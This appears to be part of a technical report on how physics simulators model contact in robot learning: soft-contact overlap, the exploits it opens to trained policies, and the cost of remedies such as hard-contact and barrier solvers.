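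This is encouraging for ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about contact exploits. A foot that stops over 5 mm and one that stops over 0.5 mm end up only 4.5 mm apart, so comparing positions barely reveals the tenfold difference in force. Training also favors motions whose simulation errors benefit the policy, whereas the tosses were not chosen for how badly a simulator predicted them.

The results also omit Isaac Gym, the physics engine used for many robot-hand policies. Abuelsamen counts 35 papers on robot hands that use it. Acosta and colleagues tried it but left it out because it didn't let users change its contact compliance, and without that its accuracy on the tosses was "quite poor".

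*Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) trained a neural network simulator on simulated cube tosses, then adjusted it on real ones and tested it on 85 tosses it had not seen. The adjustment took less than 10 minutes, and the network predicted the motion about as well as models built specially for such data. The experiment suggests that a small amount of real data can correct simulated impacts, but it doesn't rank the standard physics engines.

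### How often is contact to blame?

Few studies isolate the effect of contact when a grasp fails on hardware, though contact is easy to suspect. Abuelsamen found that when researchers did identify a cause, it was usually perception or actuation (how the motors respond to commands). Many papers only assert a cause. For example, he reports that MuJoCo Playground attributed a low-cost hand's failures to flex in the hand and proposed more accurate collision shapes as the fix, without measuring either.

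This report's clearest evidence linking a measured modelling error to real success comes from Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*. They sent the same joint targets to a real humanoid and to many simulated copies with different physics and robot settings, then compared how closely the joints followed them. They trained policies on the simulated models with the lowest, median and highest error, and tested ten policies from each on the real robot, differing only in their random training seed.

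| Error of the simulated robot | Real grasps | Objects moved to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Median | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Highest | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The gap between 8 and 0 is too large to be luck. But the error measures how the joints move, not how deep the fingers sink into an object, so a motor model that is too fast or too strong would produce the same pattern even with a perfect contact solver. In another test by Lin and colleagues, the policy's inputs mattered about as much. The robot picked up the object in 10 of 10 grasping trials when given a depth image and the object's position, but in only 2 of 10 when given the depth image alone.

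Tuning a simulation to match a robot's joint motion can leave its contact properties unknown. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026) tuned a simulated hand until its joints followed the real ones to within 0.12 to 0.18 degrees, compared with 0.80 to 3.1 degrees for the manufacturer's model. It did not identify contact stiffness or calibrate the simulated fingertip forces against the robot's sensors. A grasp could therefore close at the right speed but squeeze with the wrong force.

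When Handa and colleagues replayed recorded states of the real cube and hand in simulation with the physics switched on, the bodies sometimes overlapped. They attribute this to errors in the cube's estimated pose. Because the replay started from wrong positions, they couldn't easily use it to calibrate the cube's physics. Researchers often cite the overlap as a contact failure, but Abuelsamen argues that they usually read the result backwards.

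Their measurements make that explanation credible. On simulated test images, the pose estimator's average errors were 1.9, 4.1 and 6.9 mm along the three axes and 5.3 degrees in rotation. Errors of this size can put one side of the cube several millimetres inside a finger before the contact solver runs.

In simulation, the policy with hand-tuned randomisation reached an average of 35 target orientations in a row, but on the real hand it averaged only about 15 at best. The contact model may explain part of the gap, but so may the pose estimator or a faulty thumb wire that was present for most of the trials. Policies trained with identical settings but different random seeds also performed quite differently on hardware, so one policy's failure is weak evidence about the contact model.

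The two-pin insertion experiment described earlier comes closest to isolating the effect of contact, because its two unscaled versions differed only in the number of contact clusters used in training. But each version produced only one policy, so the random seed could account for some of the difference in their success on real hardware.

### When the softness is real

Some robots and surfaces really are soft. Cassie has rubber pads on its feet, and Acosta and colleagues suggest these are one reason its landings were fitted by softer contact settings than the cube's were. Cassie's impacts lasted tens of milliseconds, which they consider important to simulate. If a pad compresses by 5 mm on landing, the 100 N in the stopping example is the realistic force, and a rigid simulated foot would overstate it tenfold.

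With a padded fingertip, the overlap can represent the dent in the pad. Some simulated touch sensors depend on this overlap. Abuelsamen describes one that starts registering contact when the overlap exceeds 0.5 mm and stops when it falls below 0.2 mm, so it would never register a touch in a simulator that allowed no overlap.

The real pad still has to be able to compress as far as the simulated finger sinks. If the pad is 3 mm thick over a rigid core, a finger that sinks 4 mm into an object has gone through the pad and 1 mm of solid material. Real padding also stiffens as it flattens, while a simulated spring may have constant stiffness, so a value that fits a light touch can be far too low for a firm grip.

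A real foot does sink into soft ground such as sand, but a soft-contact model can match the depth and still get the sideways forces wrong, as happened with the six-legged robot in the sandbox. Sand also stays dented after the foot lifts. A simulated spring floor pushes back as the foot rises, so it can return energy that real sand would absorb.

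## Which changes to the physics or the training remove the opening, and at what cost?

The cheapest remedies change a number in the simulator's settings. Most of them make the overlap smaller without removing it.

### Tighter settings

A designer can make a soft contact shallower by shortening its time constant, but MuJoCo normally keeps that at two time steps or more. With a 4 ms step, the shortest time constant is 8 ms. Getting it down to 4 ms takes a 2 ms step, and a second of motion then needs 500 physics steps instead of 250. In general, a time constant of $T$ seconds needs at least

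$$N = \frac{2}{T}$$

steps for each second of motion. Resting depth grows with $T^2$, so twice as many steps can cut the depth to a quarter. With the impedance fixed at 0.95, the two fingers squeezing a 50 g object in the earlier example would sink 0.64 mm each at 8 ms and 0.16 mm at 4 ms. A landing foot benefits less, because its depth only halves. If the designer shortens the step but leaves the time constant alone, a resting contact stays as deep as before.

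Doubling the physics steps need not double the training time. In MuJoCo Playground, a package for training robots on GPUs, Abuelsamen reports that updating the policy takes most of the time and physics only a few percent. If physics takes 5%, doubling the steps adds 5% to the training time. The increase is probably larger for robot hands, because the time Playground spends on contact grows with the number of possible contacts, whether or not they occur. A hand task in Playground ran about six times slower than a gripper task, although the two also used different solver settings.

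Extra solver sweeps help in Bullet and PhysX, where some of the overlap comes from the solver stopping early, but they don't change softness the designer chose. For the two stacked blocks described earlier, going from four sweeps to eight cuts the leftover velocity from 6% to 0.4% if the blocks are equally heavy. If the upper block is 100 times as heavy, it only falls from 96% to 92%, and reaching 1% takes about 460 sweeps. A robot hand pressing on a light object is more like the unequal blocks.

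Sweeps are also poorly suited to a GPU, because they correct contacts one after another and a GPU is fast only when it does many calculations at once. According to Beker and colleagues, GPU versions either correct all the contacts at once, using values from the previous sweep, or correct together only contacts that don't share a body. In a grasp, every finger contact shares the held object, so the second method does little to speed up the simulation of one hand, though thousands of copies of the hand can still run in parallel.

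Capping the separation speed prevents launches and takes no extra computing time, but it makes overlap last longer. A hand that cages an object with fingers sunk into it therefore keeps its grip.

### Varying the contact during training

A designer can vary the floor's stiffness during training, rather than correct its physics, so that an exploit scores worse than the intended behavior. Suppose a bouncing gait scores 10 points on a springy floor and 1 on a stiff floor, where the robot falls, while ordinary walking scores 7 on either. A policy trained only on the springy floor learns to bounce. If half the training floors are stiff, bouncing averages 5.5 points, which is less than walking scores.

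Randomizing contact stiffness works only if the range includes floors about as stiff as the real one. If every training floor is springy, bouncing still earns the most reward. The stiffest contact in the range also limits the time step, so including a 4 ms time constant in MuJoCo requires a time step of 2 ms or less for every simulated robot. Some simulators don't let the designer change contact stiffness during training.

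That last restriction is one reason for the approach taken by Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They point out that changing any physics parameter has the same effect on the robot's motion as adding some torque at its joints:

$$M\ddot q + C + G + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{input}} + \tau_{\text{extra}}$$

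The left side holds the robot's inertia, velocity effects, gravity and contact forces under the original settings. $\tau_{\text{input}}$ is the torque the policy commands, and $\tau_{\text{extra}}$ is the combined effect of any changes to those settings. A small neural network generated $\tau_{\text{extra}}$ directly, instead of the parameters being varied, and its weights were drawn at random for each episode. The network took the robot's state as input, so the disturbance could depend on the motion, as a soft floor's would. The disturbance could add up to 50 N·m at a joint and 80 N at the robot's base.

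They trained policies for TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall and weighing about 100 kg, and compared three methods. Domain randomisation varied friction, masses, motor properties and other parameters, but not contact stiffness. Extended random force injection (ERFI) added random torques that did not depend on the robot's state. The third method used the random networks. Training used 4,096 simulated robots in Isaac Gym and nearly a billion samples.

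The researchers then tested the policies in conditions absent from training. In MuJoCo, they softened the ground by raising the contact time constant to 0.1 s, five times the default, which makes a resting contact roughly 25 times as soft. They also made the ground rough and changed the shape and mass of the feet. The robot had to walk at 0.8 m/s for a minute. They tested three policies per method, each trained from a different random seed. Another simulated test added springs to the joints. On the real robot, the policies had to walk at 0.4 m/s across a gym mat 6 cm thick.

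| Training method | Speed with springs in the joints | Soft, rough ground and altered feet | Real gym mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.00 m/s | All three fell within 6 s | All policies fell |
| ERFI | 0.06 m/s | Two fell, at 12 s and 52 s | Some policies crossed |
| Random networks | 0.36 m/s | None fell; average 0.47 m/s | All policies crossed |

The policies trained with random networks clearly did best, but even they walked at little more than half the commanded speed on the altered ground. Softness may not have caused the falls in that test, because the terrain and the feet changed at the same time. The baseline may also have been weak. Cha and colleagues report that it averaged 0.42 m/s under normal conditions when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.20 m/s error they give elsewhere for the same command.

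The test is also poorly suited to detecting contact exploits because it moved policies onto softer ground, whereas a policy that benefits from softness would fail on harder ground. Random torques don't remove the energy that a simulated floor returns, so a policy could still learn to bounce.

The method adds little computation but makes learning harder. The researchers disturbed only half of the simulated robots because they found the policy needed undisturbed robots to learn a proper gait.

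### Penalising depth

The most direct change to the reward is to penalize overlap, as *IndustReal* did by weighting and discarding episodes. Few projects do this for robot hands. Of the 21 methods for turning an object in the hand that Abuelsamen compared, three included a measure of hand-object contact in the reward, but none of them used overlap.

In a soft contact, force increases with penetration depth, so penalizing depth also penalizes grip force. With the 2,500 N/m contacts from the earlier grasp, pressing with 10 N produces 4 mm of penetration. The policy can reduce the penalty by holding the object more loosely, but this makes it more likely to drop the object.

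A policy penalized for penetration depth can lower the measured depth without relying less on overlap. If the penalty uses the deepest point, spreading a 10 N force evenly over five contacts instead of one reduces the maximum depth from 4 mm to 0.8 mm, but the total simulated force is unchanged and still comes entirely from overlap. If the program measures depth only at the fingertips, the policy can press with the middle of a finger instead.

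If a policy was trained to reduce penetration depth, a lower depth can't show that it stopped exploiting overlap. Training favours anything that lowers the measured depth, including behaviour that exploits gaps in how the program measures it. Muratore and colleagues described the same bias in simulated scores. An independent check needs a measurement that wasn't part of the reward, such as the volume of overlap across the whole hand, or a replay under a contact solver that the policy never trained on.

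### Removing the overlap with hard contact

A hard contact solver goes further, because the policy has no overlap to use. Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022), in *Dojo*, present a simulator that applies the non-penetration rule to the gap at the end of each step. If $\phi$ is that gap and $\gamma$ the contact impulse, Dojo first solves an easier version of the rule,

$$\gamma\,\phi = \kappa$$

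with a small positive $\kappa$. Both quantities must then be positive, so the bodies can't overlap, but they push on each other slightly before they touch. The solver reduces $\kappa$ in stages until the remaining gap is negligible.

They compared Dojo with MuJoCo by dropping a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a flat floor and recording how far its feet went in.

| Time step | Overlap in MuJoCo | Overlap in Dojo |
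|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Simulation failed | None |
| 0.01 s | 28 mm | None |
| 0.001 s | 46 mm | None |

In Dojo, the feet stopped less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre above the floor. In MuJoCo, shortening the time step tenfold made the feet sink deeper. Howell and colleagues don't give MuJoCo's contact settings, but the default time constant of 20 ms could explain much of the increase. With that constant and a 10 ms time step, the damping stops a foot at the first update after it enters the floor, so the foot sinks about 5 mm on average for each metre per second of landing speed. With a 1 ms time step, the contact slows the foot gradually, and it sinks about 7 mm for each metre per second.

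These depths don't show what would happen in a grasp. Abuelsamen warns against comparing published depths across simulators, because the loads differ so much. Dojo's comparison uses a falling humanoid, Drake's published figures are calculated limits for a point mass at rest, and the depths for another simulator, ComFree-Sim, are for small shapes dropped under their own weight.

Dojo simulated Atlas in real time at 65 steps per second on an ordinary processor. At that speed, simulating two million seconds of motion (a billion steps of 2 ms) would take 23 days. Abuelsamen cites 150,000 steps per second for 16,384 copies of the Shadow Hand in Isaac Gym on one GPU. If each of those steps covers 1/60 s, the same amount of motion takes about 13 minutes. Much of this gap comes from the hardware and the parallel copies rather than the contact model. However, Howell and colleagues expect their method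 to keep needing more computation per step than MuJoCo's, and it is not guaranteed to find a solution. Dojo can make up some of the difference by taking longer steps. In two walking tasks, it was stable with 50 ms steps, while MuJoCo needed 10 ms steps.

The version of Dojo described in the paper handles only points, spheres and capsules touching flat surfaces, so it could not simulate a hand holding a cup. The paper also does not establish whether policies trained in Dojo transfer better to real robots.

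### A barrier between the surfaces

*Midas* prevents overlap with a method called incremental potential contact. When two surfaces come within a set distance, the simulator adds a barrier energy that grows without limit as the gap closes. It then finds the motion that minimises the total energy, checking the path of each trial movement so that none jumps across the barrier. A later version limits each movement to closing at most about 90% of any gap, so a 1 mm gap can shrink to 0.1 mm and then 0.01 mm, but never to zero.

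The peg test described at the start used a container with 5 mm of room around the peg. In Bullet, 95% of the successful final positions were outside the range where the peg could fit without overlapping the container, while none were outside it in *Midas*. Policies trained in *Midas* also learned in fewer rounds, reaching over 90% success after about 20 rounds, compared with about 75% in Bullet.

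With only 1 mm of room, success was 85% in *Midas* and 2% in Bullet. The researchers note that the Python version of Bullet they used keeps a fixed 1 mm collision margin around objects. That margin could take up all the room in the hole, so the peg may have been too large in Bullet's geometry. The 2% result therefore doesn't show that policies need overlap to insert a tight peg in Bullet.

*Midas* gives no running times, and fewer rounds of training can still take longer if each step is slow. It also includes no trials on a physical robot, so the benefits and drawbacks on hardware are unknown.

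Newer programs run the same kind of barrier on a GPU. *IsaacIPC* (Liang and Han, 2026) connects one to Isaac Lab and can simulate many separate scenes at once. It imposes the robot's joint positions on the contact simulation, and its optional link to PhysX runs one way. If PhysX moves the robot, the object may therefore be unable to push back on the robot's fingers. That would be a serious problem for a policy that learns to press hard, since the motors would meet no resistance.

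### Spreading the force over an area

Pressure-field contact, also called hydroelastic contact, still allows some overlap but calculates the force from pressure. Each solid has an imaginary pressure that is zero at its surface and rises toward its middle. Where two solids overlap, the program finds the surface on which their pressures are equal and adds up the pressure over it to get the force.

Suppose the patch is 1 cm² and the pressure rises by 200 kilopascals for each millimetre of overlap. A 10 N squeeze then produces 0.5 mm of overlap, whether the program divides the patch into ten triangles or a thousand. This avoids the problem that Vuong and Pham found, in which extra contact points act as extra springs. It also gives simulated touch sensors a pressure pattern to read.

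A policy can still use the overlap. How deep the parts overlap depends on the pressure setting, and a hard enough push can take a part past the middle of a thin wall. In 2022, Howell and colleagues considered that Drake's version needed more computation than its ordinary contact model.

GPU versions have appeared since. The Newton engine's version represents a shape by the distance from each point in space to its surface. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) builds on Newton and adds a new solver and models of damping and friction over the contact patch. Its evaluations of factory tasks used scripted motions and did not compare trained policies, so they are not yet evidence that pressure fields prevent exploits.

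### What GPU simulators offered in late 2026

A designer who needs to simulate thousands of robots in parallel can now choose among contact models, but the most widely used ones still allow bodies to overlap.

| GPU software | How it handles contact | Source of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX | Sweeps with the PGS or TGS solver | Motion during a step and unfinished sweeps |
| MJX and MuJoCo Warp | MuJoCo's soft contact | Contact settings |
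| Newton | Several solvers, including MuJoCo Warp and Kamino | Depends on the solver |
| *IsaacIPC* | Energy barrier | None between simulated surfaces |

Kamino solves complementarity-based contact, the family of rules that includes the non-penetration rule, and can run many simulations at once. MuJoCo Warp lacks the extra pass that suppresses creep in ordinary MuJoCo, so slow sliding that a designer fixed on a CPU may return on the GPU.

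New software often reuses existing contact solvers. *Alloy* (2026), for example, combines separate solvers for cloth, liquids and sand, but its rigid bodies and robots run in MuJoCo or MuJoCo Warp. *HolidayFactory 1.0* compares its tasks with seven robot benchmarks, all of which use MuJoCo or PhysX. Changing the contact model therefore also makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Why softness persists

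Hard contact causes trouble for training methods that use the simulator's gradients (derivatives), such as the one in the trampoline experiment. Suppose a robot pushes up on a 1 kg box with 5 N. Under hard contact, increasing the push to 6 N makes no difference, because the box stays on the floor until the force reaches 9.8 N. The gradient is therefore zero, even though pushing harder would eventually lift the box. On a soft floor, the box rises slightly as the push takes some of its weight, so the gradient favors pushing harder.

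Making a soft contact stiff creates a different problem: simulation errors that grow with stiffness, impact speed and step length. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) threw simulated shapes onto a surface in MJX. With stiff contacts and the default 2 ms step, the landing position jumped back and forth as they slowly increased the throwing speed, and the gradients fluctuated wildly. Much shorter steps reduce the errors but take a prohibitive amount of computing time.

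The DiffMJX software shortens the time step only when necessary. It calculates each step with two methods of different accuracy and repeats it with a shorter step if the results differ too much. For a bouncing cube, this cut the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same amount of computing. Each parallel simulation has its own step size, so a collision in one doesn't slow the others. Adjusting the step also changes the simulated motion, which follows the soft-contact model more accurately, but the contact stays as soft as it was set to be.

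A companion method, contacts from distance, changes only the gradients. It adds small imaginary forces between bodies that aren't touching, so that a hand that misses a ball still gets a signal to move toward it. If those forces acted in the forward simulation, a robot would hover above the floor. Write $F$ for the ordinary physics, $\tilde F$ for the version with extra forces and $\text{sg}$ for an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when taking gradients. The program computes

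$$\dot x = \text{sg}(F) + \tilde F - \text{sg}(\tilde F)$$

The two $\tilde F$ terms cancel in the motion, leaving $F$, and only the middle term contributes to the gradient. The program must calculate the forward physics twice, but it calculates the gradient, which takes most of the time, only once.

Paulus and colleagues tested this by estimating the size of a real 10 cm cube from recorded tosses. When the first guess was 6 or 14 cm, ordinary gradients made little or no progress, and the added forces fixed this. They also planned motions for simulated muscle-driven hands, including one that had to catch a ball after a racket bounced it back. They did not train policies or test whether stiffer contacts removed an exploit.

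Dojo gets usable gradients from hard contact in a similar way. It computes them from solutions saved before $\kappa$ became very small, while the robot moves according to the final, hard solution. In a walking task with the four-legged Ant robot, training with these gradients took 20,000 simulation steps and 20,000 gradient calculations, compared with 200,000 simulation steps without them. The average reward was lower, at 54 compared with 64, but rewards varied widely between runs in both cases.

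The need for gradients explains only part of the preference for soft contact, however. Of the 60 robot-hand papers in Abuelsamen's survey that learn from a reward, 49 use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which doesn't need gradients from the simulator. MuJoCo Warp doesn't yet provide them. For a designer using PPO, stiffer contacts require more physics steps and make the contact problem harder to solve, but they don't remove any gradients that training relies on.
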